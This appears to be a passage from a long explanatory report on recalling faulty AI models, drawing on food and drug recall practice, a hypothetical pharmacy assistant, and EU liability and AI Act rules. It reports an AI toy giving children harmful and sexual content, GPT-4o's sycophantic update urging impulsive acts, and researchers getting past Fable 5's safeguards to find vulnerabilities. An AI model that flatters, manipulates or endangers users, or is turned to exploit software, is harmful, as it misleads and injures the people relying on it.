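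At both businesses, fresh salsa was the only dish independently linked to illness. The odds of having eaten it were 37 times as high among the sick as among the well at the first restaurant, and 13 times as high at the chain. Both figures are rough because they are based on so few people. The two salsa recipes shared one ingredient, raw jalapeño peppers. Laboratories then grew the outbreak strain from jalapeños held by an importer, and from serrano peppers and irrigation water at a Mexican farm that supplied the importer.

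People who eat salsa often eat tomatoes and peppers together, so a survey can link tomatoes to an illness that peppers caused. Investigators separated the two only when they found recipes that differed. In the meantime, growers lost tomato sales and contaminated peppers stayed on the market. *Causal Mediation Analysis of Foodborne Salmonella Outbreaks in the United States* argues that confusion over which food was responsible led to mixed public messages and contributed to the outbreak's size, about 1,500 illnesses.

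If the pharmacy had introduced the new version of model B and the new leaflet layout in the same week, their effects could be just as hard to separate, because complaints would follow both changes equally. Blaming the wrong component would also leave the faulty one running. If 50 parents a day asked model B this question, ten days spent rewriting the product instructions would allow about 90 more wrong doses.

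Some investigations never identify a single source. After a 2016 outbreak linked to imported hot peppers, investigators could not narrow the source to one type of pepper or one farm. *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Anatum Infections Linked to Imported Hot Peppers* lists incomplete company records as one possible reason why they could not complete the trace to one of the restaurants.

### The teddy bear whose model changed

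In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of toys with AI chatbots. A teddy bear called Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy, told the testers where to find dangerous objects and discussed sexual practices in detail. According to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, the toy was built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI suspended the developer, and FoloToy said it would withdraw the bear for a safety audit.

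Sales soon resumed, and it became harder to say which model the bear used. Futurism reported that GPT-4o had been the default when Kumma gave some of its worst replies, and that customers could choose the model through a web portal. Two of the options were now GPT-5.1 models, also from OpenAI. But AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The two accounts may describe different dates, or Coze may have been passing requests to another company's model. Either way, someone who bought a bear after the relaunch could not assume it would behave like the one PIRG had tested.

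A default setting is also weaker evidence than a record of which model answered, because two identical bears could run different models depending on what their owners chose in the portal.

Even if GPT-4o wrote the replies, the cause could lie in the model, FoloToy's instructions to it, missing filters, or the length of the chats, some of which lasted up to an hour. OpenAI treated the affair as a developer breaking its usage policies. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the harmful instructions to "the AI system (GPT-4o) embedded in the toy". An investigator could help decide between these views by replaying PIRG's questions to GPT-4o with and without FoloToy's instructions, both at the start of a chat and after an hour of conversation.

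### What incident reports record

The OECD's entry names a model, which many complaints do not. But the name GPT-4o has covered several dated releases, so the entry does not identify the version. The entry's summary is also marked as AI-generated.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes 29 standard criteria for such reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Officials and experts narrowed these down from 88 candidates, drawing partly on the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose entries name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. The framework is meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and compare incidents between countries, and the name of a company or product is often enough for that. To trace forward from an incident, an investigator also needs the version and the time of the answer.

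Makers of biological medicines have found that asking for a version doesn't guarantee getting it. These medicines, which include insulin and many cancer treatments, are produced with living cells. According to *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product*, small changes in manufacturing can alter their effects, so EU law requires side-effect reports to identify both the brand and the batch.

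*Biosimilars in Oncology* cites a 2020 study of Dutch hospitals by Klein and colleagues, in which 76% of side-effect reports for one large group of biological medicines had a traceable brand name but only 5% had a batch number. Some products' barcodes don't include the batch number, so a nurse or doctor has to copy it from the package by hand. Another review, *EU pharmacovigilance regulatory requirements of anticancer biosimilar monoclonal antibodies*, reports that clinicians don't routinely record even the brand name.

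Between 1998 and 2004, more patients in Europe developed a rare condition in which the body stops making red blood cells. Investigators eventually linked the rise to a manufacturing change in Eprex, a drug for anaemia. *Biosimilars 101* notes that identifying the drug responsible was slow and difficult, even though only three drugs of this type were on the market at the time. The brand name couldn't reveal the manufacturing change because it stayed the same. Model B's alias also stayed the same when what it referred to changed on 24 November.

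The rule doesn't cover synthetic copies of biological medicines. One company's synthetic version of the bone drug teriparatide has eleven brand names across Europe, so a safety officer could receive eleven reports about the same drug and think they concerned different products.

The medicines assistant's software already holds the version and the answer identifier, so the complaint form can fill in both fields automatically. This gives the assistant an advantage over a hospital ward.

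## Withdrawing a faulty model and finding its outputs

After the replays, the pharmacy has good evidence that the new version of model B is faulty. If the provider still offers the August version, the pharmacy can switch back within minutes by requesting it by name. But switching back doesn't help the parents who have already read "15 ml". Food and drug companies use recalls to deal with the same problem when a faulty product has left the factory.

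### How a food or drug recall runs

The FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2025) defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers to violate its laws. A removal takes the product out of the supply chain. A correction deals with the product where it is, for instance by relabelling it or monitoring patients who have used it. Companies usually start recalls themselves, and the FDA then classifies each one by the level of danger.

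| Class | Expected harm | A comparable answer from the medicines assistant |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Take a double dose of warfarin after missing one |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril |
| III | Harm is unlikely | Keep these tablets in the fridge (when a cupboard would do) |

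The last column is only illustrative. For a customer with kidney disease, the ibuprofen answer might belong in Class I. One class usually fits every tablet in a contaminated lot because they share the same fault, but a faulty model can give both harmless and dangerous wrong answers. The pharmacy would therefore do better to classify groups of answers than the model as a whole.

The company also writes a recall strategy, which sets out how it will notify people and whether the recall will stop at wholesalers, continue to shops or reach consumers. How far it goes depends on the danger and on how widely the product has spread. The company notifies everyone who received the product from it (its consignees). Any consignee that sold the product on unchanged then notifies its own customers, which the FDA calls a sub-recall.

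A consignee that repackaged a recalled product or used it as an ingredient has made a new product, which may need its own recall. FDA investigators may then look at how much of the recalled ingredient went into the new product and whether a later step, such as cooking, removed the hazard. In an AI product, a comparable step would be a pharmacist checking every answer before the customer saw it.

The recall strategy includes effectiveness checks because a notice only works if people read it. The federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Recall strategy*, sets five levels for these checks. At Level A the company contacts every consignee, at Level B more than 10% of them, at Level C 10%, at Level D 2%, and at Level E none. FDA staff also visit, phone or email some consignees to confirm that they received the notice and followed it.

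Suppose the pharmacy messaged 1,000 parents about the paracetamol error and ran a Level C check by phoning 100 of them at random. If 85 had corrected the dose, the pharmacy could estimate that 85% of all parents had, give or take about seven percentage points. Around 150 would still be using the wrong dose, and the pharmacy would have to phone the other 900 parents to find most of them.

Many companies also hold practice recalls. Staff pick a lot without warning and try to account for every unit, usually within a time limit. If a factory made 25,000 bags of lot M1 but can account for only 24,000, it has found a gap in its records before anyone has fallen ill.

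### One ingredient in many brands

In July 2018, companies began recalling valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, because some of it contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The contaminated ingredient came from Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceuticals, a Chinese manufacturer that supplied many tablet makers. The contamination probably began when Huahai changed its process in 2012. According to *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan*, chemists found the impurity by chance during other tests, because routine batch checks did not cover it.

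Rudolph, Enners and colleagues (2020) report in *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* that 16 companies in Germany recalled batches of more than 30 generic drugs. A patient who switched brands could therefore have ended up with the same contaminated ingredient, just as a customer who switches between two AI products may get the same model from both. Products made with valsartan from some other factories stayed on sale. Wood reports in *Valsartan Recall Expanded by FDA and European Medicines Agency* that 22 countries had issued recalls by August.

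The FDA took months to list all the affected US products, as the FDA's running log of announcements shows.

| Date | Addition to the US recall list |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2018 | Three recalls, of tablets labelled Major, Solco and Actavis |
| 27 July | Three companies that had repackaged the tablets, with six more recalling or expected to |
| 9 August | Camber's tablets, whose ingredient came from a second manufacturer, Hetero Labs |
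| 20 to 22 August | 14 lots from Torrent, then all its unexpired valsartan |
| 24 October | One more lot from a repackager |
| 22 March 2019 | More repackagers, this time of valsartan from Aurobindo |

Repackagers caused much of the delay, because their own names were on the bottles. The FDA had put some of them on its list of unaffected products and had to remove them. The Major tablets were recalled only to retail level because staff in health facilities gave them directly to patients, while the Solco and Actavis recalls extended to consumers. Patients checked whether their tablets were affected by comparing the company, drug code and lot number on the bottle with the FDA's list.

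The FDA told patients to keep taking recalled valsartan until they had a replacement. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, one extra case of cancer might occur among them over their lifetimes, whereas untreated high blood pressure raises the risk of heart attack and stroke. Rudolph and colleagues cite a study from Ontario in which 10.7% of patients on recalled valsartan had not filled a prescription for an alternative three months later.

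Demand also moved to other drugs. In Germany, dispensing of candesartan, a similar drug, rose by 73% between the second quarter of 2018 and the end of 2019. German health insurers contract for particular products, and the number of candesartan prescriptions for which the contracted product was unavailable rose from 1,400 in June 2018 to 406,100 in November 2019. Pharmacists could usually supply another product, and the researchers found no sign that fewer people got treatment overall.

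When a related drug, losartan, turned out to contain a similar impurity, the FDA temporarily allowed some manufacturers to sell tablets with up to about ten times the usual limit to help prevent a shortage. It calculated that six months of exposure at that level would make no meaningful difference to cancer risk.

### Three jobs in an AI recall

The pharmacy has to stop the faulty model, tell the people who relied on it, and correct what they did with its answers. Existing tools are much better at stopping a model than at the other two jobs.

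| Job | Tools the pharmacy can use | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Fixed version names, gateway blocks, a provider's rollback to an earlier version | Stored answers and old chats that contain its text |
| Tell people | Answer records linked to accounts, app messages, phone calls | Customers without accounts, and relatives they passed the advice to |
| Correct what they did | Pharmacists' calls, purchase records, edits to reminders and saved notes | Doses that somebody has already taken |

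Blocking model B prevents new answers from it but doesn't remove its old ones. If the gateway has cached the 15 ml answer, another parent can still receive it. The answer also remains in the first parent's chat, where it could mislead the next model. The pharmacy therefore has to clear the cache and add a correction to each affected chat.

Notice of a faulty model passes from one company to the next, like a chain of sub-recalls. Model B's provider can notify the gateway, and the gateway can notify the pharmacy, but only the pharmacy knows who its customers are. A provider's changelog or status page reaches developers, but few parents will read either.

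The message has to be specific, for the same reason the FDA told patients to keep taking valsartan. If the pharmacy told customers to disregard everything the assistant had said, some might stop taking a medicine it had correctly told them to take. A better message for the customer on lisinopril would be: "On 2 December our assistant told you that ibuprofen was safe with your lisinopril. This was wrong. Please keep taking your lisinopril, and speak to a pharmacist before taking any more ibuprofen."

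Correcting what people did in response to the outputs takes the most work. If the assistant also set phone reminders, the pharmacy can change a reminder for "15 ml at 8 pm". It can use purchase records to find customers who bought ibuprofen after asking about it. But a pharmacist has to phone the mother to find out how much paracetamol her child has had and whether the child needs medical care.

Withdrawing model B also puts more work on the others. If all its questions went to model A, A's load would rise from 6,000 to 9,000 questions a day. If the contract with A's provider allowed only 8,000, the other 1,000 would fail or fall back to model C, which the pharmacy may not have approved for them. The pharmacy could accept a limited risk for a while, as the FDA did with losartan, by keeping model B for questions about opening hours and deliveries and blocking it for questions about doses.

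### How many answers are suspect

Suppose a pharmacist's check of the assistant found nothing wrong on 13 November, and the pharmacy discovered the fault in model B on the evening of 13 December. The harmful answers must have come from the 30 days in between. The alias began pointing to the faulty version at the start of 24 November, 10 days into that period.

| What the records contain | Calculation | Suspect answers |
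|---|---|---|
| Only the product's name | 30 days × 10,000 | 300,000 |
| The model's name | 30 days × 3,000 | 90,000 |
| The model's version | 20 days × 3,000 | 60,000 |

A pharmacist reading one answer a minute would need 5,000 hours to read 300,000 answers and 1,000 hours to read 60,000. If the pharmacy has kept the text, it can also search the answers by subject. At 50 questions a day about infant paracetamol, the faulty version gave about 1,000 such answers in 20 days. A pharmacist could read those in 17 hours. At the 18% error rate from the replays, about 180 would be wrong.

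The other 59,000 answers from that version may contain different mistakes. A pharmacist could check a random sample of 600. If all 600 were right, the error rate among the rest would probably be below 0.5% (roughly 3/600, at 95% confidence). That could still mean nearly 300 wrong answers, so the pharmacy might check more of the answers about high-risk drugs such as warfarin.

The FDA's manual has a similar rule of thumb for medical devices. If a design change caused the problem, investigators should ask whether the manufacturer has recalled everything it distributed since the change and, if not, why not. For model B, the equivalent would be recalling all 60,000 answers since 24 November, unless the pharmacy could show that some were safe.

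If the fault lay in one host's copy of model C, the pharmacy would have 30,000 suspect answers if it had recorded only model names. Recording the host as well would reduce that to 15,000. If the faulty copy also produced half of the 400 drafts that model A rewrites each day, the pharmacy could use the parent identifiers to find another 6,000 suspect answers.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

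- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI rolls out the update.
- **Sunday 27 April:** Late at night, it changes the system prompt to reduce the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** It starts to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.

In FDA terms, the new prompt was a correction and the rollback was a removal. OpenAI rolled the model back in stages to avoid causing new problems across the service. During the rollout and the rollback, two people using ChatGPT at the same time could have had different versions. After the rollout finished and before the rollback began, everyone had the new version, first with its original prompt and then with the corrected one. Every version was called GPT-4o, so the model name and date on a saved chat might not be enough to identify the version.

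OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Afterwards it published two posts explaining what had happened, and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to describe known limitations in its release notes. Neither post mentions reviewing the conversations from those days or contacting the people who had them.

A public explanation was probably enough for most flattering replies. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a small share of them would be many people. Someone the update had encouraged to quit a job, for example, would have had to see the news and connect it to the advice they had received, without help from OpenAI.

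### Claude Fable 5's removal and return

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a US export control order. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, required it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

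The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in its tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow finding.

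The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to a Politico report quoted by 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to tell Anthropic it no longer needed an export licence. Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

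Neither of Anthropic's posts describes a review of the answers that Fable 5 gave before the suspension. Ordinary customers needed such a review less than ChatGPT's users did, because the government was worried about misuse of the model, not bad advice. Warnings would have gone to the owners of any software that attackers had probed with Fable 5's help. Anthropic retained conversations for 30 days, so it had the data to search for these cases, but it would have had to start by early July, before the first conversations expired.

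### What happened to products that used Fable 5

Fable 5's withdrawal disrupted at least one product that depended on it. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, still offered the model in its chat assistant on 13 June. Anyone who selected it got an error, according to GitLab's incident report, *Duo* (2026). GitLab's engineers removed the model from the product, and users had to choose another one themselves.

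In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that it did not know if or when the model would return. Vercel later restored it under the same name, `anthropic/claude-fable-5`. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, explains that the model was the same but its safety classifiers had changed, and advises developers to set up fallbacks for requests that the classifiers block. A product that followed this advice might send some questions to Opus 4.8 in July that Fable 5 had answered in June. An investigator would need an answer's date, or a separate version number for the classifiers, to identify which safeguards applied to it.

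Anthropic also restored the model at different times on different routes. It restored access through its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A company that used several routes therefore had to track the model's status on each one.

An error like GitLab's is inconvenient but easy to notice. But if a product switches to another model automatically, it can keep running after a withdrawal without anyone noticing the change. For a medicines assistant, the pharmacist should choose and test the replacement in advance.

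### How a blocked model can come back

A gateway's fallbacks can lead back to a model that somebody has blocked. LLM Gateway's undated notice, *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, describes how it prevented this. The company had a usage-policy matter to settle with Anthropic, which it does not link to the export order. It blocked Fable 5 on both of its routes, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, and stopped its router from choosing the model as a fallback. Requests for the model returned error 410, the standard web code for something that has been removed.

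A less thorough block can leave another way in.

| What the pharmacy blocks | How the faulty model can still answer |
|---|---|
| The alias for model B | A fallback rule requests the faulty version by its dated name |
| Model B at its own provider | The gateway finds the same version on a cloud platform |
| Model C at one host | The gateway sends the request to the other host, which has the same weights |
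| The name "model C" | A fallback uses a model built from C under another name |
| The hash of model C's weights | A host serves a rounded or further-trained copy, which has a different hash |

Whether the third case matters depends on the cause of the fault. If one host damaged its copy by rounding the weights, the other host's copy is a reasonable replacement. If the fault is in the weights that C's developer published, both hosts have it. A model built from C might have it too, or further training might have removed it. The tests for derived models can help find candidates, but the pharmacy would then have to try the harmful questions on each one.

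A provider's own fallback can also reintroduce a withdrawn model. If the pharmacy blocked Opus 4.8 at its gateway but kept using Fable 5 with Anthropic's fallback turned on, Opus 4.8 could still answer some of the questions that Fable's classifiers flagged.

A practice recall would reveal many of these gaps. The pharmacy could block model C in a test copy of the assistant, make the other models unavailable one at a time, and see which model answered. Staff could also pick a past version of model B and try to list every customer who had received an answer from it. If the gateway's bill showed 60,000 calls and staff could match only 57,000 to customers, a real recall would miss the customers behind 5% of the calls.

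### Weights that nobody can call back

When a company withdraws a closed model, such as Fable 5, it turns the model off on computers that it or its partners control. The developer of an open-weight model can't turn off copies that other companies have downloaded, so those companies can keep running the model on their own machines.

The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but unlike a drug manufacturer, it often has no list of customers to notify. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that people can run open models on any suitable computers, so there is no complete central record of where the models are. Download counts give only a rough idea of how widely a model is used, since one company may download it many times and another may copy a single download to thousands of machines.

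A developer might not know about a large user of its models. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of the models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If a fault in it went unnoticed for 30 days, Airbnb would have about 7.5 million summaries to check, and Alibaba would have no sales record identifying Airbnb as a user.

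These details come from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, published on 20 November. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warn that Chinese open-weight models are spreading through the US economy. They note that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing its origin. The valsartan repackagers similarly changed the labels on bottles, but they had to keep records.

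A new name can hide the model a product is built on. Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. If Moonshot had announced a fault before then, a company using Composer 2 would have had no reason to think the warning applied to it.

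The time removal would take is less certain. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this on the $5 billion programme Congress set up to replace telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In their foreword, however, they estimate that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

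DoorDash, the food delivery company, gave the committees a more direct estimate. It had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. It expected to take six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash knows which models it uses. Removal across the economy could take much longer, because many companies would first have to find out whether their suppliers' products contain the models.

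To make that search easier, the chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

Governments have some experience removing named AI products from their own systems. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to find and remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services. An IT department can search its phones for an app called DeepSeek and block the company's website. But if a supplier built a customer-service tool on DeepSeek's open weights under a different name, these measures would miss it.

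## Who must keep the records, and who pays when the model is unknown

In the examples so far, the pharmacy has kept records voluntarily. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US laws on AI incidents would require it to record which model and version wrote each answer. An injured customer in the EU can probably claim compensation from the pharmacy without that record. In the United States, she may have to rely on a rule that California judges created for cases about a pregnancy drug.

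### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. Many of these duties would have started in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amendments from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the new dates. The postponed duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

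Answering questions about medicines is not on the Act's list. The assistant would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needed outside approval, which depends mainly on its intended purpose. A chatbot that repeats a leaflet may not be a device, but one that works out a dose for a particular child probably is. Suppose the medicines assistant is high-risk, so the duties that apply to it start in August 2028.

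Even then, some of the Act's duties might not apply. A system already on the market by that date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and it is unclear whether moving model B's alias to a new version would count. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where medical-device law and similar rules already give equal protection, and it may limit the Act's duties on logging, recalls and suppliers in those areas.

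Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The pharmacy is the provider of the medicines assistant, although other companies run all three models. The pharmacy is also the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system.

| Article | What the pharmacy must do | From | Must it record the model and version behind each answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
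| 12 | Build in automatic logging | 2 August 2028 | No |
| 19 and 26 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 August 2028 | No |
| 20 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules | 2 August 2028 | No |
| 25 | Sign written agreements with suppliers of models and other parts | 2 August 2028 | Only if the agreement requires it |
| 50 | Mark text as AI-generated | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for older systems) | No |
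| 73 | Report and investigate serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 August 2028 in practice | No |

### Logs that need not name a model

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs should help people recognise risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result, but they need not include the model's name or version.

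A regulator could argue that the pharmacy can't notice a substantial modification unless it records when model B's alias moves. A single entry dated 24 November would be enough to record that. It would identify the version behind any later answer from model B, but not whether A, B or C wrote a particular answer.

Providers must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control. The gateway and the model companies hold much of the evidence, and neither article requires them to keep it for the pharmacy.

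Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. If the pharmacy deleted the log of the 2 December answer on 2 June, a customer could still have two and a half years to start a claim under the EU's new product liability rules.

### What model companies must share

Article 25 is the pharmacy's best chance of getting version records from its suppliers. The 2026 amendments added suppliers of AI models to the article's fourth paragraph, which already covered suppliers of tools, services and components. The pharmacy and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the pharmacy needs to meet its duties. The amendments also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking this rule.

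The pharmacy could ask for the exact version and a serving code with every answer, arguing that it can't investigate an incident without them. A model company might reply that a public changelog is enough. The article leaves the two sides to negotiate this, and the pharmacy is usually the smaller party.

The paragraph exempts free, open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose AI models. Read literally, it might require the company that published Model C's weights to have a written agreement with every business that builds a high-risk system on them, including pharmacies the company doesn't know about.

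A different paragraph applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original company must then share its documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should make that change. A model company may therefore be able to avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of service.

### Withdrawals, incidents and labels

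The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a company whose high-risk system breaks the Act's rules to immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform distributors and deployers. If the system is dangerous, the company must also investigate the causes and notify the authorities. A mother using the app at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal use. So the pharmacy could comply by blocking model B and notifying the authorities, without finding the parents who read the wrong dose.

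Article 73 normally requires a company to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This would help preserve the pharmacy's own software for replays, but model B's provider could still retire the August version that week.

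For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The pharmacy would report an overdose under medical-device law, which requires software to have an identifier that includes its version. The report might therefore identify release 4.2 of the assistant, but that release uses three models to answer questions.

A company that makes both the model and the high-risk product generally reports incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. If one faulty model causes incidents in several products, the reports could therefore go to several places. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on a standard form, and a compulsory field for the model version would make such reports easier to connect.

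Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text. According to the European Commission, the mark has to show that the text came from AI, so all three of the assistant's models could use the same one. The Commission also excludes short sequences of numbers, which might exempt a bare reply of "15 ml". Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) adds that AI agents must disclose whom they are acting for, which here would be the pharmacy, not the model's provider.

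### Whom an injured customer can sue in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software.

Suppose the pharmacy launches the assistant in France in January 2027. Model B outputs a paracetamol dose of 15 ml for a child instead of 7.5 ml. The child's mother gives that dose for three days, and the child suffers liver damage.

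Software is a product under the new directive. The pharmacy's name is on the assistant, so the pharmacy counts as its manufacturer even if other companies wrote the code and run the models. The family has to prove that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that the child was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. It doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or know which model answered.

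Model B's provider may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If so, the family can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover money from the other. A disclaimer in the app can't reduce what the family is owed under the directive.

A missing record therefore costs the pharmacy more than it costs the family. If a court awarded €200,000 and the log showed that model B had answered, the pharmacy could try to recover some or all of the money from B's provider. Without the log, the pharmacy would struggle to show whose model was at fault and would probably pay the whole sum. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market. At the storage price assumed earlier, keeping ten years of the assistant's records, including the text, would cost about $24 a month by the end of that period.

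The family's case also has a weak point. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against the Austrian publisher Krone-Verlag that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained a harmful health tip. The tip was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also exclude information from the definition of a product.

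The pharmacy could argue that "15 ml" is only information. The family could reply that the assistant produced the wrong dose itself, as a faulty calculator would, whereas a newspaper prints what a columnist wrote. The family's argument seems stronger, but no court can have ruled on it yet under the new directive.

### Whether a model on another company's server is a component

A component can be any item, tangible or intangible, that is part of a product or connects with it. It can also be a "related service", meaning a digital service the product needs to perform one or more of its functions.

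If the assistant used only model B, B would fit the definition of a related service well, because the assistant couldn't answer without it. But with routing, model A takes over when B is down and the customer notices nothing, so B's provider could argue that no function depends on its service. The pharmacy could reply that B is an intangible item connected to the assistant, which is enough even if B isn't a related service. The recitals support the pharmacy, since they treat software as a product even when people reach it through a network or the cloud.

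The pharmacy's control over the connection also matters, because a component maker is liable only if the pharmacy made, authorised or consented to the integration. By requesting "model-b-latest", the pharmacy arguably consents in advance to every new version, but it doesn't consent to a cheaper model that one of C's hosts secretly serves in place of C. A court might still hold that host liable by treating the host's service, which the pharmacy authorised, as the component.

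Control also affects the pharmacy's defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates within its control. The pharmacy would probably be liable for a bad new version of model B. It might have a defence if a different model had been secretly substituted and it had test results showing this.

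B's provider has a defence if the fault came from the assistant's design or the pharmacy's instructions. In the invented replays, most of the wrong doses appeared only when the new version and the new leaflet layout were used together, so each company could blame the other's change.

Two other definitions also fit models badly. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. If an American company answers requests from a server in Ohio, the importer could be the gateway or the pharmacy, or there may be no importer. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. That exclusion might protect a university that published model C's weights, but it is less likely to protect the hosts, which charge for access.

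### What happens in court when there is no log

Once the family has presented a plausible claim, it can ask the court to order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the route receipt, the system prompt and the leaflet passage. If the pharmacy refuses, the court must presume that the assistant was defective, though the pharmacy can try to prove otherwise.

The order covers only evidence the pharmacy has. A pharmacy that never recorded the route might therefore avoid a presumption that would apply to one that kept the record and hid it. This weakens the incentive to keep good logs.

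The family can also get a presumption in other ways. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family needs to show only that a defect is likely. An assistant that doubles the dose in the leaflet it was supposed to follow has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, and a screenshot and a copy of the leaflet might be enough to show that.

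The directive also lets an injured person who can't identify a responsible company in the EU ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. If the distributor doesn't do so within one month, it becomes liable itself. This resembles the one-step-back rule in food law.

The rule adds nothing when the pharmacy offers an assistant under its own brand, because the pharmacy is already liable as the manufacturer. It would matter if the pharmacy offered a foreign developer's chatbot under the developer's name. Even then, the pharmacy would only have to name a company, not a model, and it could do that from its purchase contract without checking any logs.

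### Two hunters and a pregnancy drug

In the United States, a customer could sue the pharmacy for negligence. She might also be able to use product liability law, but that is less certain. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, describes the results of applying existing rules to software as inconsistent. If the pharmacy had gone bankrupt, she might want to sue the company behind the model instead. If no log showed which model answered, she would normally lose, because a plaintiff has to prove whose product injured her.

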